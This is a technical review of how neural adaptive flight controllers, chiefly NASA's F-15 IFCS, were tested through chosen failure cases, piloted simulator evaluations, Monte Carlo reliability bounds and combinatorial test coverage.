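According to the project summary *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, the main rule was to test only failures that the team could perform safely at subsonic speed, judging by handling and structural loads. Pilots tried every candidate failure in a simulator before flight. Because the failures existed only in software, the pilot could switch one off and return the aircraft to normal.

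The canards were convenient because the team could gradually remove the aircraft's pitch stability by changing one number, the canard multiplier. The locks made the aircraft asymmetric, which changing the multiplier could not do.

The need to switch off a failure safely also limited how severe it could be. Bomben and colleagues explain that the team excluded locks beyond 4 degrees because the aircraft would jolt if it suddenly returned to its normal configuration. A detected fault or another aircraft's wake could trigger that return at any moment. The 4-degree limit was therefore based on what the team could safely undo, and it is little evidence of how large a lock the controller could handle. The project did not try to find the controller's limit in flight.

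Structural loads also restricted the tests. When the remaining surfaces compensate for a failure, they move to combinations of positions that do not occur in ordinary flying, and these can overload part of the airframe even in a gentle manoeuvre. The team used a computer model to predict 45 loads at 20 places on the aircraft. For Gen 2, the team flew only manoeuvres and conditions in which no predicted load exceeded 70 percent of the design limit load, the greatest load the airframe is designed to meet in service.

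The original plan included supersonic flight, but the project dropped it because of design difficulties and limited money and time.

### What the list leaves out

The most important omission is the approach and landing. IFCS was meant to help pilots land damaged aircraft, but neither envelope extends below 15,000 feet, and both require the flaps to be up. The tests could show that a pilot kept control at altitude, but not that the pilot would also manage the approach, when the aircraft is slow, its flaps and landing gear change the airflow, and there is little height in which to recover from an oscillation.

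The published set also applies only one failure at a time. Combined failures matter for damage tolerance, because an impact strong enough to jam a stabilator may well bend the structure around it. But pairing each of the five locks with each of the eight multipliers would add 40 failure cases and raise the total from 364 combinations to 1,404. Mackall and colleagues had already called failure testing one of the most challenging parts of the work because of the many types and combinations of failures.

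Each failure also appears abruptly and then stays the same, whereas a tear can spread and an actuator can weaken gradually. A growing failure is a particular problem for a network that learns online, because the weights it learns early in the failure carry over into the later stages.

The set has no failures of the ailerons, the rudders or a single canard, and no missing surfaces. The only stabilator failures are of the left one, although the control system could have locked either one in any position. Leaving out the right stabilator omits little, since the aircraft is nearly symmetrical and a failure on the right should produce roughly a mirror image of one on the left.

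The list covers more kinds of damage than it names. Gen 2 corrects errors without identifying their cause, so it responds in the same way to any two kinds of damage that have the same effect on the equations of motion. Each canard multiplier can therefore stand for every kind of damage that reduces pitch stability by the same amount. However, the list covers only damage whose effects resemble those of the listed failures, and the equations for a missing surface show how much the effects can differ.

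### Stuck, missing and partly destroyed surfaces

Take the equation of motion from the first section and separate the left stabilator from the other surfaces:

dx/dt = A x + B_r u_r + b_L u_L

Here u_L is the left stabilator's deflection from trim, and b_L is the column of B that gives its effect. B_r and u_r do the same for the remaining surfaces. If the stabilator sticks at an angle c from trim, the equation becomes

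dx/dt = A x + B_r u_r + b_L c

The last term is now a constant push that the controller can't change. The matrix A stays the same, because the stuck surface still has air flowing over it and helps to steady the aircraft. If the surface locks at its trim position, c is zero and the push disappears, so the only effect is that the controller can no longer use that surface.

If the stabilator tears away, the equation becomes

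dx/dt = (A − A_L) x + B_r u_r + d

A_L is the part of the aircraft's natural stability that came from air loads on the left stabilator. The constant d appears because the stabilator carried some load in steady flight, and losing that load upsets the balance. The missing weight also shifts the centre of gravity, which slightly changes the remaining terms. Because only one side has lost its tail surface, A_L affects roll as well as pitch, so a gust that raises the angle of attack will now also roll the aircraft, even if no control moves.

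None of the 13 failures combines these effects. A locked stabilator no longer provides control but still contributes to stability, while a canard multiplier reduces stability equally on both sides and leaves the stabilators working. Good results on each separately do not show that the controller could handle both kinds of loss at once, especially since the surviving stabilator would have to restore stability and balance with half the usual control.

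Engineers can use simulation to study such damage without risking an aircraft. West Virginia University built an approximate F-15 model for this purpose by adapting a program that NASA had distributed to universities for a 1990 design competition. The original program calculated aerodynamic forces from look-up tables for the whole aircraft. The university's researchers divided these tables to isolate the contribution of each control surface and added new tables for the canards, as Battipede, Gili and colleagues describe in *Comparative analisys of neural control systems within the NASA IFCS F-15 WVU* (2003).

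They then assumed that any failure of a surface is equivalent to a loss of "aerodynamic efficiency", which a single number can represent. The number can change during a run, so the model can represent a blocked surface, a partly destroyed one or, in principle, damage that spreads. If η is the fraction of the left stabilator that still works, one way to write the idea is

dx/dt = [A − (1 − η) A_L] x + B_r u_r + η b_L u_L + (1 − η) d

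The surface is whole when η is 1 and gone when η is 0. This single number reduces the surface's rolling and pitching effects by the same proportion. But a stabilator that loses its outer half loses a larger share of its rolling effect than of its pitching effect, because the outer part is farther from the aircraft's centreline.

The published tests made less use of this model than they could have. *Post-Failure Analisys of an Adaptive Predictor-Corrector Neural Controller on a Flight Simulator* (Battipede, Gili and colleagues) compares a conventional controller with four neural ones after a single failure, a left stabilator jammed at −5 degrees. *Performance Comparison of Different Neural Augmentation for the NASA Gen_2 IFCS F-15* (Perhinschi, Burken and colleagues) covers a wider range of failures, all of them jams. Two of these, a left canard locked by itself and a right stabilator locked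 at +8 degrees, are absent from the published Gen 2a set.

The controllers performed differently when the stabilator locked at +8 degrees. The aircraft became unstable both without a network and with a sigma-pi network, the type used in Gen 2. Two other networks, one with a layer of hidden neurons and one that added neurons where its errors were large, kept the aircraft stable but left average pitch-rate errors of 0.5 and 0.9 degrees per second. After a −4 degree lock, they left almost none. An error of 0.9 degrees per second would make the nose drift 9 degrees in ten seconds unless the pilot intervened.

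Perhinschi and colleagues do not state whether they measured the angles from trim, so +8 degrees may not be twice the severity of the largest lock on the NASA menu. They also tested a more general version of the control laws, with dynamic inversion in yaw and a network that multiplied its inputs. The flown Gen 2 design had dropped both features, so the test does not prove that the flown controller would have lost stability. It still shows that a ranking of controllers can change when the failure goes beyond the range that is safe to fly, since the sigma-pi network had worked in every milder case.

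### Checking between the training points

Flight conditions vary continuously, so no list can contain them all. The 2002 guide by Mackall and colleagues addresses this problem for the pre-trained network, whose data came from a finite set of points. Each part of the network took three to five inputs. A grid with ten values for each of five inputs has 100,000 points, about the size of the largest training set in the guide's sample specification, but the aircraft will almost always be between those points.

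The guide recommends checking that the interpolated wind-tunnel data has no gaps and that the network's output does not jump between training points. Engineers do this by changing one input in small steps and calculating the slope of the output and how quickly that slope changes. A sudden change may come from a fault in the data or the network, or from real aerodynamics, so an engineer has to examine it. The guide advises particular care near the speed of sound, where the correct values can change quickly.

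This is an early form of input coverage, because it concerns how well the tests fill the space of flight conditions. The guide's sample data show its use and its limits. The table gives one stability coefficient at Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, and compares the guide's expected value at each test point with the average of the two neighbouring training values.

| Sideslip at test point | Neighbouring training values | Their average | Expected value in the guide |
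|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5° | 0.000371 and 0.000930 | 0.000651 | 0.000650 |
| 6.25° | 0.000930 and −0.001758 | −0.000414 | −0.000415 |
| 8.75° | −0.001758 and −0.004445 | −0.003102 | −0.003103 |
| 11.25° | −0.004445 and −0.005766 | −0.005106 | −0.005108 |

The expected values are almost exactly the averages, so they appear to come from linear interpolation between the training points. The training values at 2, 7.5 and 12.5 degrees also lie on straight lines between the values at 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees, which suggests that the original data had a point only every 5 degrees.

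Such a test can catch a network that has only memorised its training points. Finding out whether the aircraft itself behaves unexpectedly at 7 degrees of sideslip would take new wind-tunnel or flight measurements, because the training value and the expected value are both based on the assumption that it does not.

The guide also calls for testing the whole boundary of the input range, or a sufficient sample of it, instead of only the corners and midpoints. For example, the pre-trained network's limit on angle of attack changes at Mach 0.85 when the aircraft is below 25,000 feet, well away from the corners of the speed and altitude ranges. The online-learning network in Gen 1 also had internal boundaries. It divided its inputs into regions and returned the stored value for the nearest one, so its output could jump as the aircraft crossed from one region to the next. Learning moved these boundaries,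 so a check made before a flight might not apply by the end of it.

A range that suits a healthy aircraft may also be too narrow for a damaged one. The canards could deflect to +15 degrees, but the pre-trained network's data stopped at +5 because their normal schedule never went further. A multiplier of −0.5 would turn a scheduled −12 degrees into +6, which is outside the data. The network's software would then use +5 instead and calculate derivatives for the wrong canard position. Gen 2 avoided this problem by using a simplified aerodynamic model instead of the pre-trained network. For any controller that relies on such a network, engineers have to list the failures before they set the training ranges, because each failure can take the aircraft to conditions it would never reach when healthy.

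## Flying the failures in piloted simulators

Once a team has listed the failures to test, it can simulate them with anything from a short desktop program to a full-size cockpit on a moving platform. The choice affects what a test can find, because some faults of a neural controller appear only on the real flight computer, and others only when a pilot is reacting to the aircraft at the same time as the network.

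### The simulator ladder

Jacklin and colleagues rank simulators by fidelity, which is how closely they reproduce the real aircraft and its equipment.

| Simulator | What it adds | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | The control laws and a linear model of the aircraft | Comparing learning algorithms and estimating stability margins |
| Workstation | Nonlinear aerodynamics, actuator behaviour and sensor errors | Testing stability and learning, mostly with scripted inputs |
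| Cockpit simulator | A cockpit and a view outside | Piloted tests |
| Hardware in the loop | The actual flight computer | Checking timing, interfaces and responses to faults |
| Aircraft in the loop | The real aircraft on the ground, or a rig with its actuators and wiring | The same checks, with real sensor noise and some structural effects |
| Motion-based simulator | A moving cockpit | Piloted tests with some of the physical sensations of flight |

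Jacklin and colleagues advise saving money by using the lowest-fidelity simulator as much as possible. Engineers can compare many algorithms on a desktop model and take only the most promising designs further. Realistic models of the aerodynamics and the flexing structure take a long time to build, so they are worth building only after simpler simulations have shown that the basic learning works.

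The linear model has no term for the constant push of a stuck surface (b_L c in the previous section). It also misrepresents the learning law, which is nonlinear. If the pilot doubles a stick movement, the learning signal Z and the network's inputs B_a both roughly double, so their product, which drives the weights, roughly quadruples. Jacklin and colleagues recommend comparing the linear results with those of a nonlinear model to check that the earlier analysis still applies.

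Flight hardware matters because computers differ in their numerical routines and in how they handle errors. It also introduces real communication delays, like the one that helped cause oscillation in Gen 2.

A simulator can be high on this ladder in one respect and low in another. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe an F-15 simulator at Dryden with a main computer, a cockpit with an electric stick, a projected outside view and connections for external hardware. The Gen 2a team could connect the real network computer to it, but the description includes no motion system. In *Control Reallocation Strategies for Damage Adaptation in Transport Class Aircraft*, Gundy-Burlet, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2003) simulated a C-17 military transport in a moving cockpit at NASA Ames, but with an outdated version of the aircraft's own control system.

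### How a pilot evaluates a controller

An evaluation needs a task with a measurable standard, because a pilot who flies gently may never provoke the problem. In *A Piloted Evaluation of Damage Accommodating Flight Control Using a Remotely Piloted Vehicle*, Cunningham, Cox and colleagues devised a short task for a 5.5 percent scale model of an airliner. The pilot sat in a cockpit on the ground and flew by a computer-drawn view. The task started with the display showing the aircraft 100 feet too high and 100 feet to the left, with 1,800 feet to go. The pilot had about 15 seconds to make an S-turn and pass through a target box with the wings level, on a 3-degree descent. Markers on the display showed whether the result was on target, desired or adequate. This was a flight test, but the same task would work in a simulator.

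The pilot then rates the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale by answering three questions in order:

1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7 to 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4 to 6. If so, it is 1 to 3.

Engineers often group the ratings into Level 1 (1 to 3), Level 2 (4 to 6) and Level 3 (7 to 9). Within each level, the rating depends on how hard the pilot had to work, so two controllers can produce equally accurate landings and still earn different ratings. The steps between ratings are also unequal, which an average hides. Going from 2 to 3 reflects a minor complaint, while going from 6 to 7 means that the pilot no longer considers adequate performance achievable with a tolerable workload.

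Software inserts the failure at a recorded moment, so engineers can separately examine what happens before and after the network adapts. Gupta and colleagues propose criteria for three things: the disturbance during the failure and adaptation, the response to the pilot's commands after adaptation, and unwanted motion in other axes, such as banking when the pilot only wanted to pitch. A single rating for the whole run would combine all three.

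In their own computer runs of canard failures with negative multipliers, the network noticeably reduced the initial pitch disturbance but made no visible difference to the response when the stick moved afterwards. A pilot who rated only the later response would have found no benefit from the network.

How much the network learns also depends on the pilot's inputs. In one simulated canard failure, the pilot made a series of doublets, quick stick movements one way and then the other, at about the time of the failure. The network learned from the errors these movements produced. It would have had much less to learn from if the pilot had held the stick still.

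The pilot has to fly the same task with the network on and off to show what it contributes. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) describes a plan for the F-15 to assess handling without adaptation, then assess the change with adaptation on, and then introduce failures. Engineers record the aircraft's motion, the pilot's comments, and how far and fast the controls move.

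Gupta and colleagues tried to predict handling from recorded motion alone. They fitted the pitch response to a formula for a simple aircraft:

pitch rate / stick position = K (s + L_α) e^(−Ts) / (s² + 2ζωs + ω²)

K is a gain, L_α describes how lift changes with angle of attack, ω is the natural frequency, ζ is the damping, and T is a time delay that represents all the small lags in the system. Engineers adjust these values until the formula matches the recorded response, then check whether they fall within the ranges a military standard sets for each level of handling.

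For the healthy F-15, the fit gave a damping of 1.1, a frequency of 2.9 radians per second and a delay of 0.005 seconds. For the damaged aircraft with a trained network, the values were 0.63, 2.02 and 0.026. The delay was still small, but the formula matched the damaged aircraft less well, so the prediction is least reliable in the failure cases, where the team most needs it, and cannot replace a pilot.

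### Damaged transport aircraft at NASA Ames

Gundy-Burlet and colleagues tested neural controllers on two large aircraft in full-motion simulators. Like Gen 2, the design used a reference model, dynamic inversion and online-learning networks, but it added pre-trained networks and a system for reallocating control. For example, if the elevators on the tail could not produce enough pitch, the controller could move the ailerons on both wings in the same direction.

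Four pilots, three from NASA and one from an airline, flew the Boeing 747-400. In the most severe landing test, all the tail surfaces froze at trim. Only one pilot managed to land with the 747's ordinary controls, by steering with engine thrust, a technique that pilot had extensive experience with. Every pilot landed safely with the neural controller, even when another aircraft appeared on the runway and they had to switch to the adjacent runway from 500 feet.

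This is good evidence for the complete system but weak evidence for its learning network. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues acknowledge that the neural system would not have helped significantly in this failure without control reallocation. The comparison was with the 747's ordinary controls, so it cannot show how much benefit learning added beyond reallocation.

The study measured workload by movement of the control column. When the stabilizer, the main horizontal tail surface, froze 3 degrees nose-down and the rudder froze 5 degrees off centre, pilots using the ordinary controls had to deflect the column about four times as far in pitch as in the undamaged aircraft. They all asked the copilot to supply the force needed to hold it. The neural controller greatly reduced the deflection. It also changed what the column did, holding the aircraft's attitude automatically where the ordinary 747 needed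 manual trimming, so some of the reduction would have occurred without any learning.

The frozen-tail test exposed another weakness in this measure. With the neural controller, the pilots moved the column less far in pitch than in an undamaged 747 with ordinary controls, but faster than in any undamaged case. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues suspected that the cause was dead bands, parts of the column's travel that had little effect. Because the controller did not identify which surfaces had failed, it commanded the useless elevators to their limits before passing the remaining command to the ailerons.

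The C-17 study compared three ways of reallocating control. The older controller used this fixed sequence, called a daisy chain. A second used linear programming, a method of finding the best solution within set limits, to calculate how to distribute each command. A third followed a hand-tuned table that brought in the other surfaces earlier. Five pilots from NASA and the Air Force flew four scenarios.

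| Failure | Situation | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All tail controls frozen | Landing | Broadly similar in pitch, with the table slightly better and more consistent |
| Ailerons and spoilers frozen | Landing | Average roll rating of 6.6 for the daisy chain and 5.2 for the table, with linear programming in between |
| Two engines out on one side | Overweight takeoff | Slight preference for the table |
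| Seven successive failures | Descent under simulated missile attack | Level 1 on average for linear programming, Level 2 for the others |

The last scenario tested accumulating damage, which the published F-15 set did not include. It began with a frozen stabilizer at 23,000 feet and added failures of the elevators, rudder, flap, aileron and spoilers on the way down. Finally, an engine seized as the engines came out of reverse thrust. The table had done best in the simpler failures, but here it ran out of nose-up control during part of the descent, and the crew had to reconfigure the aircraft quickly. If the team had tested only single failures, it would have chosen a controller that did worse in this combined scenario.

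The ratings support conclusions about the complete controllers more than about any one component. The two newer controllers also had an adaptive critic, so they differed from the older controller in two ways at once. *An Adaptive Critic Approach to Reference Model Adaptation*, by KrishnaKumar, Limes and colleagues, explains that the critic tunes the reference model that turns the pilot's inputs into desired motion. The team also left the C-17's own controller out of the comparison because the simulator had only an early version of it. Pilots said that all three neural controllers took less work than the real aircraft with two engines out, but they were comparing a simulator with their memory of flying.

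Flying all the way to the runway exposed a problem that the F-15 flights could not have found, because they tested the networks only at altitude. In an earlier experiment, the adaptive system handed over to a simpler controller as soon as the wheels touched the ground. The adaptive system's corrections for the damage suddenly disappeared, and the aircraft became hard to control. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues found that the handover worked acceptably if the neural controller stayed on until the aircraft had slowed down.

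### Seven learning methods under the same failures

A comparison of learning methods is fairer when the rest of the controller stays the same. Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues compared seven methods this way in *Implementation and Evaluation of Multiple Adaptive Control Technologies for a Generic Transport Aircraft Simulation*, using computer runs that prepared for a piloted study. Every method corrected the same dynamic inversion controller and received the same inputs. The team tuned each method on the undamaged aircraft against a fixed standard for tolerating time delay.

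The team also avoided giving the controller too accurate a model of the aircraft. The simulator used wind-tunnel data, while the controller's onboard model came from a separate aerodynamic calculation. If both had used the same data, dynamic inversion would have looked unrealistically robust.

Eight NASA test pilots then evaluated the seven methods in a motion simulator at Ames. The failures included damage to the left side of the tail, changes in the effect of the controls, and combinations of these. Pilots made large attitude changes and flew approaches and landings in a crosswind. For one control failure, the average rating for the attitude changes improved from 5 without adaptation to 3 with a hybrid method that both corrected the commands and updated the onboard model. However, the hybrid did worse than e-modification, the type of learning law used in Gen 2, when the failure made motion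 in one axis disturb another.

Pilots gave many of the better ratings to methods that kept the aircraft's response predictable and roughly in proportion to the stick movement. A method can follow the reference model closely in an unpiloted run and still make the aircraft's response hard to predict. The ranking from unpiloted runs is therefore a reasonable way to choose which methods to test with pilots, but a poor substitute for those tests.

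### The Gen 2a test card

The F-15 team used test card HQ-02, the sample card in Larson and colleagues, to check whether Gen 2a handled acceptably on a healthy aircraft away from its usual flight condition. An engineering pilot flew pitch captures (moving the nose to a chosen angle), bank-to-bank turns and a tightening 3 g turn, and found the handling good in all three at both high and low dynamic pressure.

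The card also recorded the jolt when the network disconnected. Any correction the network has been adding disappears at that point, so the size of the jolt roughly indicates how much the network was contributing.

| Manoeuvre | Sideways acceleration, high pressure | Sideways acceleration, low pressure | Yaw rate, high pressure | Yaw rate, low pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch captures | 0.08 g | 0.03 g | 0.7°/s | 0.25°/s |
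| Bank-to-bank turns | 0.06 g | 0.03 g | 0.3°/s | 0.25°/s |
| 3 g tightening turns | 0.07 g | 0.03 g | 0.35°/s | 0.35°/s |

The change in vertical acceleration was zero every time. The project's pilot had set limits of 0.5 g sideways and 2 g vertically for any disconnection, and the largest jolt was 16 percent of the sideways limit. It came after a pitch manoeuvre, which should need little yaw control, so a tester who had recorded only the pitch response would have missed it.

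The card also records that four of the yaw network's weights and the network's yaw command kept growing throughout each test, even though the aircraft was healthy and there should have been little to learn. Gen 2a also made old weights decay, so continued growth means that new yaw errors were adding to the weights faster than the decay reduced them.

The test still passed because the weights remained well below 1 and the disconnection jolts were small. That was a reasonable judgement about handling during the test, but the test did not show where the weights would settle. If the sideways jolt had kept growing in proportion to time, a run about six times as long would have reached the 0.5 g limit. The weight decay, weight limits and safety monitors would probably have intervened first, but this test card did not check that. A stronger test would have continued until the weights stopped growing,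 or limited their growth as well as the jolt.

### Pilots and networks adapting together

Piloted tests can reveal problems that arise when the pilot and the network adapt to a failure at the same time. The pilot quickly learns how much stick movement gives the required response, while the network changes that response. If the aircraft becomes more sensitive just as the pilot has learned to make larger movements, the pilot overshoots, corrects and may overshoot again. The network then adapts to the resulting error as well. This can turn a small mismatch into a pilot-induced oscillation, even if the controller was stable with a fixed series of inputs.

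A pilot can also keep a controller working in conditions where it fails a scripted test. In Gen 2a simulations of structural loads, scripted stick movements sometimes caused a safety monitor to disconnect the network almost immediately, typically with the largest stabilator locks and the most severe canard failures. Larson and colleagues instead replayed inputs recorded from a human pilot, who had compensated for the reduced stability and the tendency to oscillate. The recorded inputs include those corrections, but they cannot adjust if the aircraft behaves differently on the next run.

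Habboush and Yildiz (2022) argue that adaptive controllers remain uncommon in piloted flight because of unfavourable interactions with pilots. They propose a mathematical model of a pilot who adapts and responds after a delay. Engineers could use such a model to look for bad interactions in many simulator runs without a human pilot. The model would represent only the pilot behaviour that its designers had included, so real pilots would still have to check the results.

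The main weakness of these studies is the small number of pilots. Four safe landings in the damaged 747 are encouraging, but four in a row would still happen about 32 percent of the time if each attempt had a one-in-four chance of ending badly. In the C-17 wing-control failure, the difference between average ratings of 6.6 and 5.2 is a total of seven rating points across five pilots, so one pilot's dislike of a controller could account for much of it. Cunningham and colleagues used one pilot and generally did not repeat their tests, so they reasonably describe the result as an initial screening study.

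In their study, the flight test engineer switched on the loss of stability when the pilot gave the word, so the pilot was ready for it. This is a sensible precaution with a real aircraft, and it still allows a fair comparison between controllers if every run follows the same procedure. But it provides little evidence about the first seconds of an unexpected failure, when a surprised pilot might make a large correction and the network would learn from it. In a simulator, testers can vary the timing, include runs with no failure and avoid telling the pilot which controller is active. These measures require more runs, which give the pilot more practice at handling the failures.

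## Deciding how many simulation runs to make

A team can make thousands of batch runs, many more than it could with a pilot, because a computer flies them from scripted or recorded stick inputs. The team still has to decide how many to make and what to change between them. A full grid tests every combination of a few chosen values for each parameter. Monte Carlo testing draws the values at random. Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for any small set of parameters of a given size, such as any three parameters in three-way coverage, in at least one run. These designs support different claims, so the number of runs depends on what the team wants to claim.

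### Full grids

Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, describes the grid as a common way to test adaptive controllers and calls it Monte Carlo analysis, although nothing in it is random. Engineers set a range for each parameter and choose test values within it. They space the values evenly if they know nothing about the parameter, or more closely around the value they expect. Then they run every combination. With v values for each of k parameters, the number of runs is

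N = vᵏ

Jacklin's example has three parameters with five values each. The paper gives the number of combinations as 3⁵, or 243, but the correct number is 5³, or 125.

The number of runs is the number of values per parameter raised to the power of the number of parameters, so adding parameters increases it much faster than adding values. In the example, using ten values instead of five raises the total from 125 runs to 1,000, while using eleven parameters instead of three raises it to 48,828,125. If each run simulates ten seconds of flight in real time, 125 runs take 21 minutes and 48.8 million take more than 15 years.

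A team can save time by testing only the two extremes of each parameter. Eleven parameters then need 2,048 runs, which take less than six hours but cover only the corners of the parameter space. Jacklin argues that certification authorities would not accept a grid that left large regions unexplored.

A grid also repeats values, so the 125-run grid tries only five values of each parameter, 25 times each. If only one parameter affects the result, the team has tested just five values of it, whereas 125 random runs would have tested 125. A grid works best for a few parameters with naturally discrete values, such as the failures and network settings on the Gen 2a menu.

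### Random draws and the zero-failure bound

In Monte Carlo testing, the computer draws every parameter afresh for each run, and the team estimates how often the controller fails. A simple formula applies when no run fails. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn run fails. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so if the draws are independent, all N runs pass with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the team wants to rule out a failure rate of p or worse. It chooses a small number a, the risk it will accept that such a bad controller passes every run by luck. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to a and taking logarithms gives

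N = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 percent confidence, a is 0.05. With p = 0.001, N is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995. At this confidence level, N is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time for ten-second runs on one computer at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.5 days |
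| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 11 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 950 years |

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a team that varies 60 parameters needs no more runs than one that varies three. This is the main advantage of random sampling over a grid.

The 95 percent is the confidence level of the test procedure, meaning that a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would complete 2,995 runs without a failure only 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the controller under test fails less often than that, which would also depend on what the team knew beforehand.

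If the team decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs more runs, about 4,700, to support the same claim. If engineers fix the fault that caused a failure, they have to start counting again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

### What the bound assumes

The formula uses the number of independent tests, which may be smaller than the number of runs. The Gen 2a team replayed recorded pilot inputs in its structural load simulations. Suppose a team makes 3,000 runs from 30 such recordings, and whether the controller fails depends mainly on the pilot's inputs. The team then has closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000. If none of 30 independent tests fails, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 percent.

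The simulated runs also have to sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur in real flight. If a dangerous condition occurs in one flight in 100 but in only one simulated run in 1,000, the test will understate the failure rate it causes by a factor of ten. This is a serious problem when simulating damage. The F-15 team chose its 13 failures because pilots could fly them safely, so drawing them with equal probability would not reproduce how often each kind occurs in real aircraft. The result would be the controller's failure rate across those 13 cases, which is useful for comparing two controllers but does not predict accidents.

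Finally, the simulator has to respond as the aircraft would, which can be checked only against flight data, and the scoring software has to detect any failure that occurs.

### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Jacklin notes that certification authorities often want failure rates below 10⁻⁹, from one system or from several redundant systems together. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can establish such a rate.

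As in the zero-failure bound, a program that fails with constant probability p on each input fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to 10⁻⁹, p must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. One copy of the system would then run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

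Butler and Finelli examined several ways around this problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment they cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent per input to less than 0.1 percent after six fixes. Extending that trend, they calculated that the team would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

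Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and fail independently, the vote will be wrong about three times in a trillion. But an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, found far more shared failures than independent failures would produce. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single version is reliable enough.

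The argument assumes that copies of the system are expensive, so that a team can rarely test more than ten. Desktop simulation weakens that assumption. A thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real flight, could make three billion ten-second runs in about five weeks. However, those runs would support a claim of one failure in a billion per ten seconds of flight. Supporting the same claim per flight hour would take 360 times as many runs, or about 34 years on the same computers. The simulator and the distribution of test conditions would also have to be accurate to the same degree. If one flight in a million contains a condition that the simulator gets wrong, no number of failure-free runs can support a claim of one in a billion.

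A neural controller for damaged aircraft may not need such a low failure rate in every situation. Suppose damage serious enough to need the controller occurs once in ten million flight hours. If the controller then fails in one case in 100, it adds one accident per billion hours, and 299 runs with realistic damage and no failures would support that one-in-100 rate. If the network stays on all the time, it still needs the lower rate in healthy flight, where an aircraft spends nearly all its hours. Jacklin warns that a malfunctioning adaptive controller could make a healthy aircraft unflyable.

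Other researchers think smaller claims about reliability can be supported. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically are "relatively modest". For batch runs of a flight controller, a failure rate of one in 1,000 is a realistic target.

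### Covering every combination of three parameters

Some faults appear only with a particular combination of parameter values, which a random batch of runs may miss. *Parametric Analysis of Antares Re-entry Guidance Algorithms Using Advanced Test Generation*, by Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues, describes two parameters that interacted in NASA Ames simulations of a capsule returning from the Moon. The team labelled the quarter of runs that landed closest to the target "best". When one parameter was in the lowest third of its range and the other in the highest third, 82 percent of runs were in the best group. When the two were reversed, 79 percent were. Varying one parameter while holding the other fixed would have given misleading results for both.

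Combinatorial testing guarantees that such combinations occur. With three switches, each off (0) or on (1), testing every setting takes eight runs, but four runs (000, 011, 101 and 110) include every combination of any two switches. The reduction in runs grows with the number of parameters because each run tests many pairs at once. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, but the test generator used in the Ames study covered every pair in 11 runs and every combination of three in 26.

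That generator was Testgen, a program from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Barrett describes in *A Combinatorial Test Suite Generator for Gray-Box Testing*. It takes the parameters one at a time. For each new parameter, it gives the existing runs whichever values cover the most missing combinations, then adds runs for any combinations still missing. The resulting set of runs is small but not necessarily the smallest possible. An engineer divides the range of each continuous parameter into bins. Testgen chooses a bin for each run, and the computer then draws a random value from it.

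Barrett compares pairwise coverage with random testing for 20 inputs with ten values each. Testgen covers every pair of input values in 212 runs. A random batch of the same size would miss any given pair with probability 0.99²¹², or about 12 percent, although the paper gives 22. A random batch needs about seven times as many runs to be nearly certain of covering every pair.

Testgen also has features that suit a flight controller:

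- It can exclude impossible combinations, such as the speeds and altitudes at which the F-15 research system would disconnect.
- It can include particular runs, such as the known worst cases.
- It can make one parameter depend on another, so that a lock angle applies only when a surface has locked.
- It can apply three-way coverage to some parameters and weaker coverage to the rest.

Three-way coverage reduces the number of runs less when a few parameters have many values. The failure cases, network settings, envelopes, flight conditions and manoeuvres considered earlier for Gen 2a give 4,368 combinations. Three-way coverage needs at least 14 × 13 × 6 = 1,092 runs, because every failure case must be tested with every network setting in every manoeuvre. That is a quarter of the full grid, which is a useful reduction but much smaller than the one for 20 switches.

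A team can also measure the coverage of tests it has already run, because any set of tests, however chosen, covers some share of the combinations (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2013). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists results for one spacecraft control system whose existing tests covered 94 percent of the pairs but only 83 percent of the three-way combinations and 67 percent of the four-way ones.

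### The 487 runs of an IFCS controller

In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) applied three-way coverage to a version of the IFCS controller. They used a Simulink model that researchers had built in 2001 to help understand neural networks. They planted no errors in it and did not know whether it contained any.

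They varied eight gains in the PID compensator and three learning gains in the networks, with five bins for each. The arithmetic shows how much three-way coverage saves:

- Eleven gains form 165 groups of three, since (11 × 10 × 9) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 165.
- Each group has 5³ = 125 combinations of bins, so the tests have to cover 165 × 125 = 20,625 combinations.
- Each run covers 165 of them, one for each group, and no design can cover them all in fewer than 125 runs.
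- The team's design used 487 runs, about one for every 100,000 in the full grid of 48,828,125.

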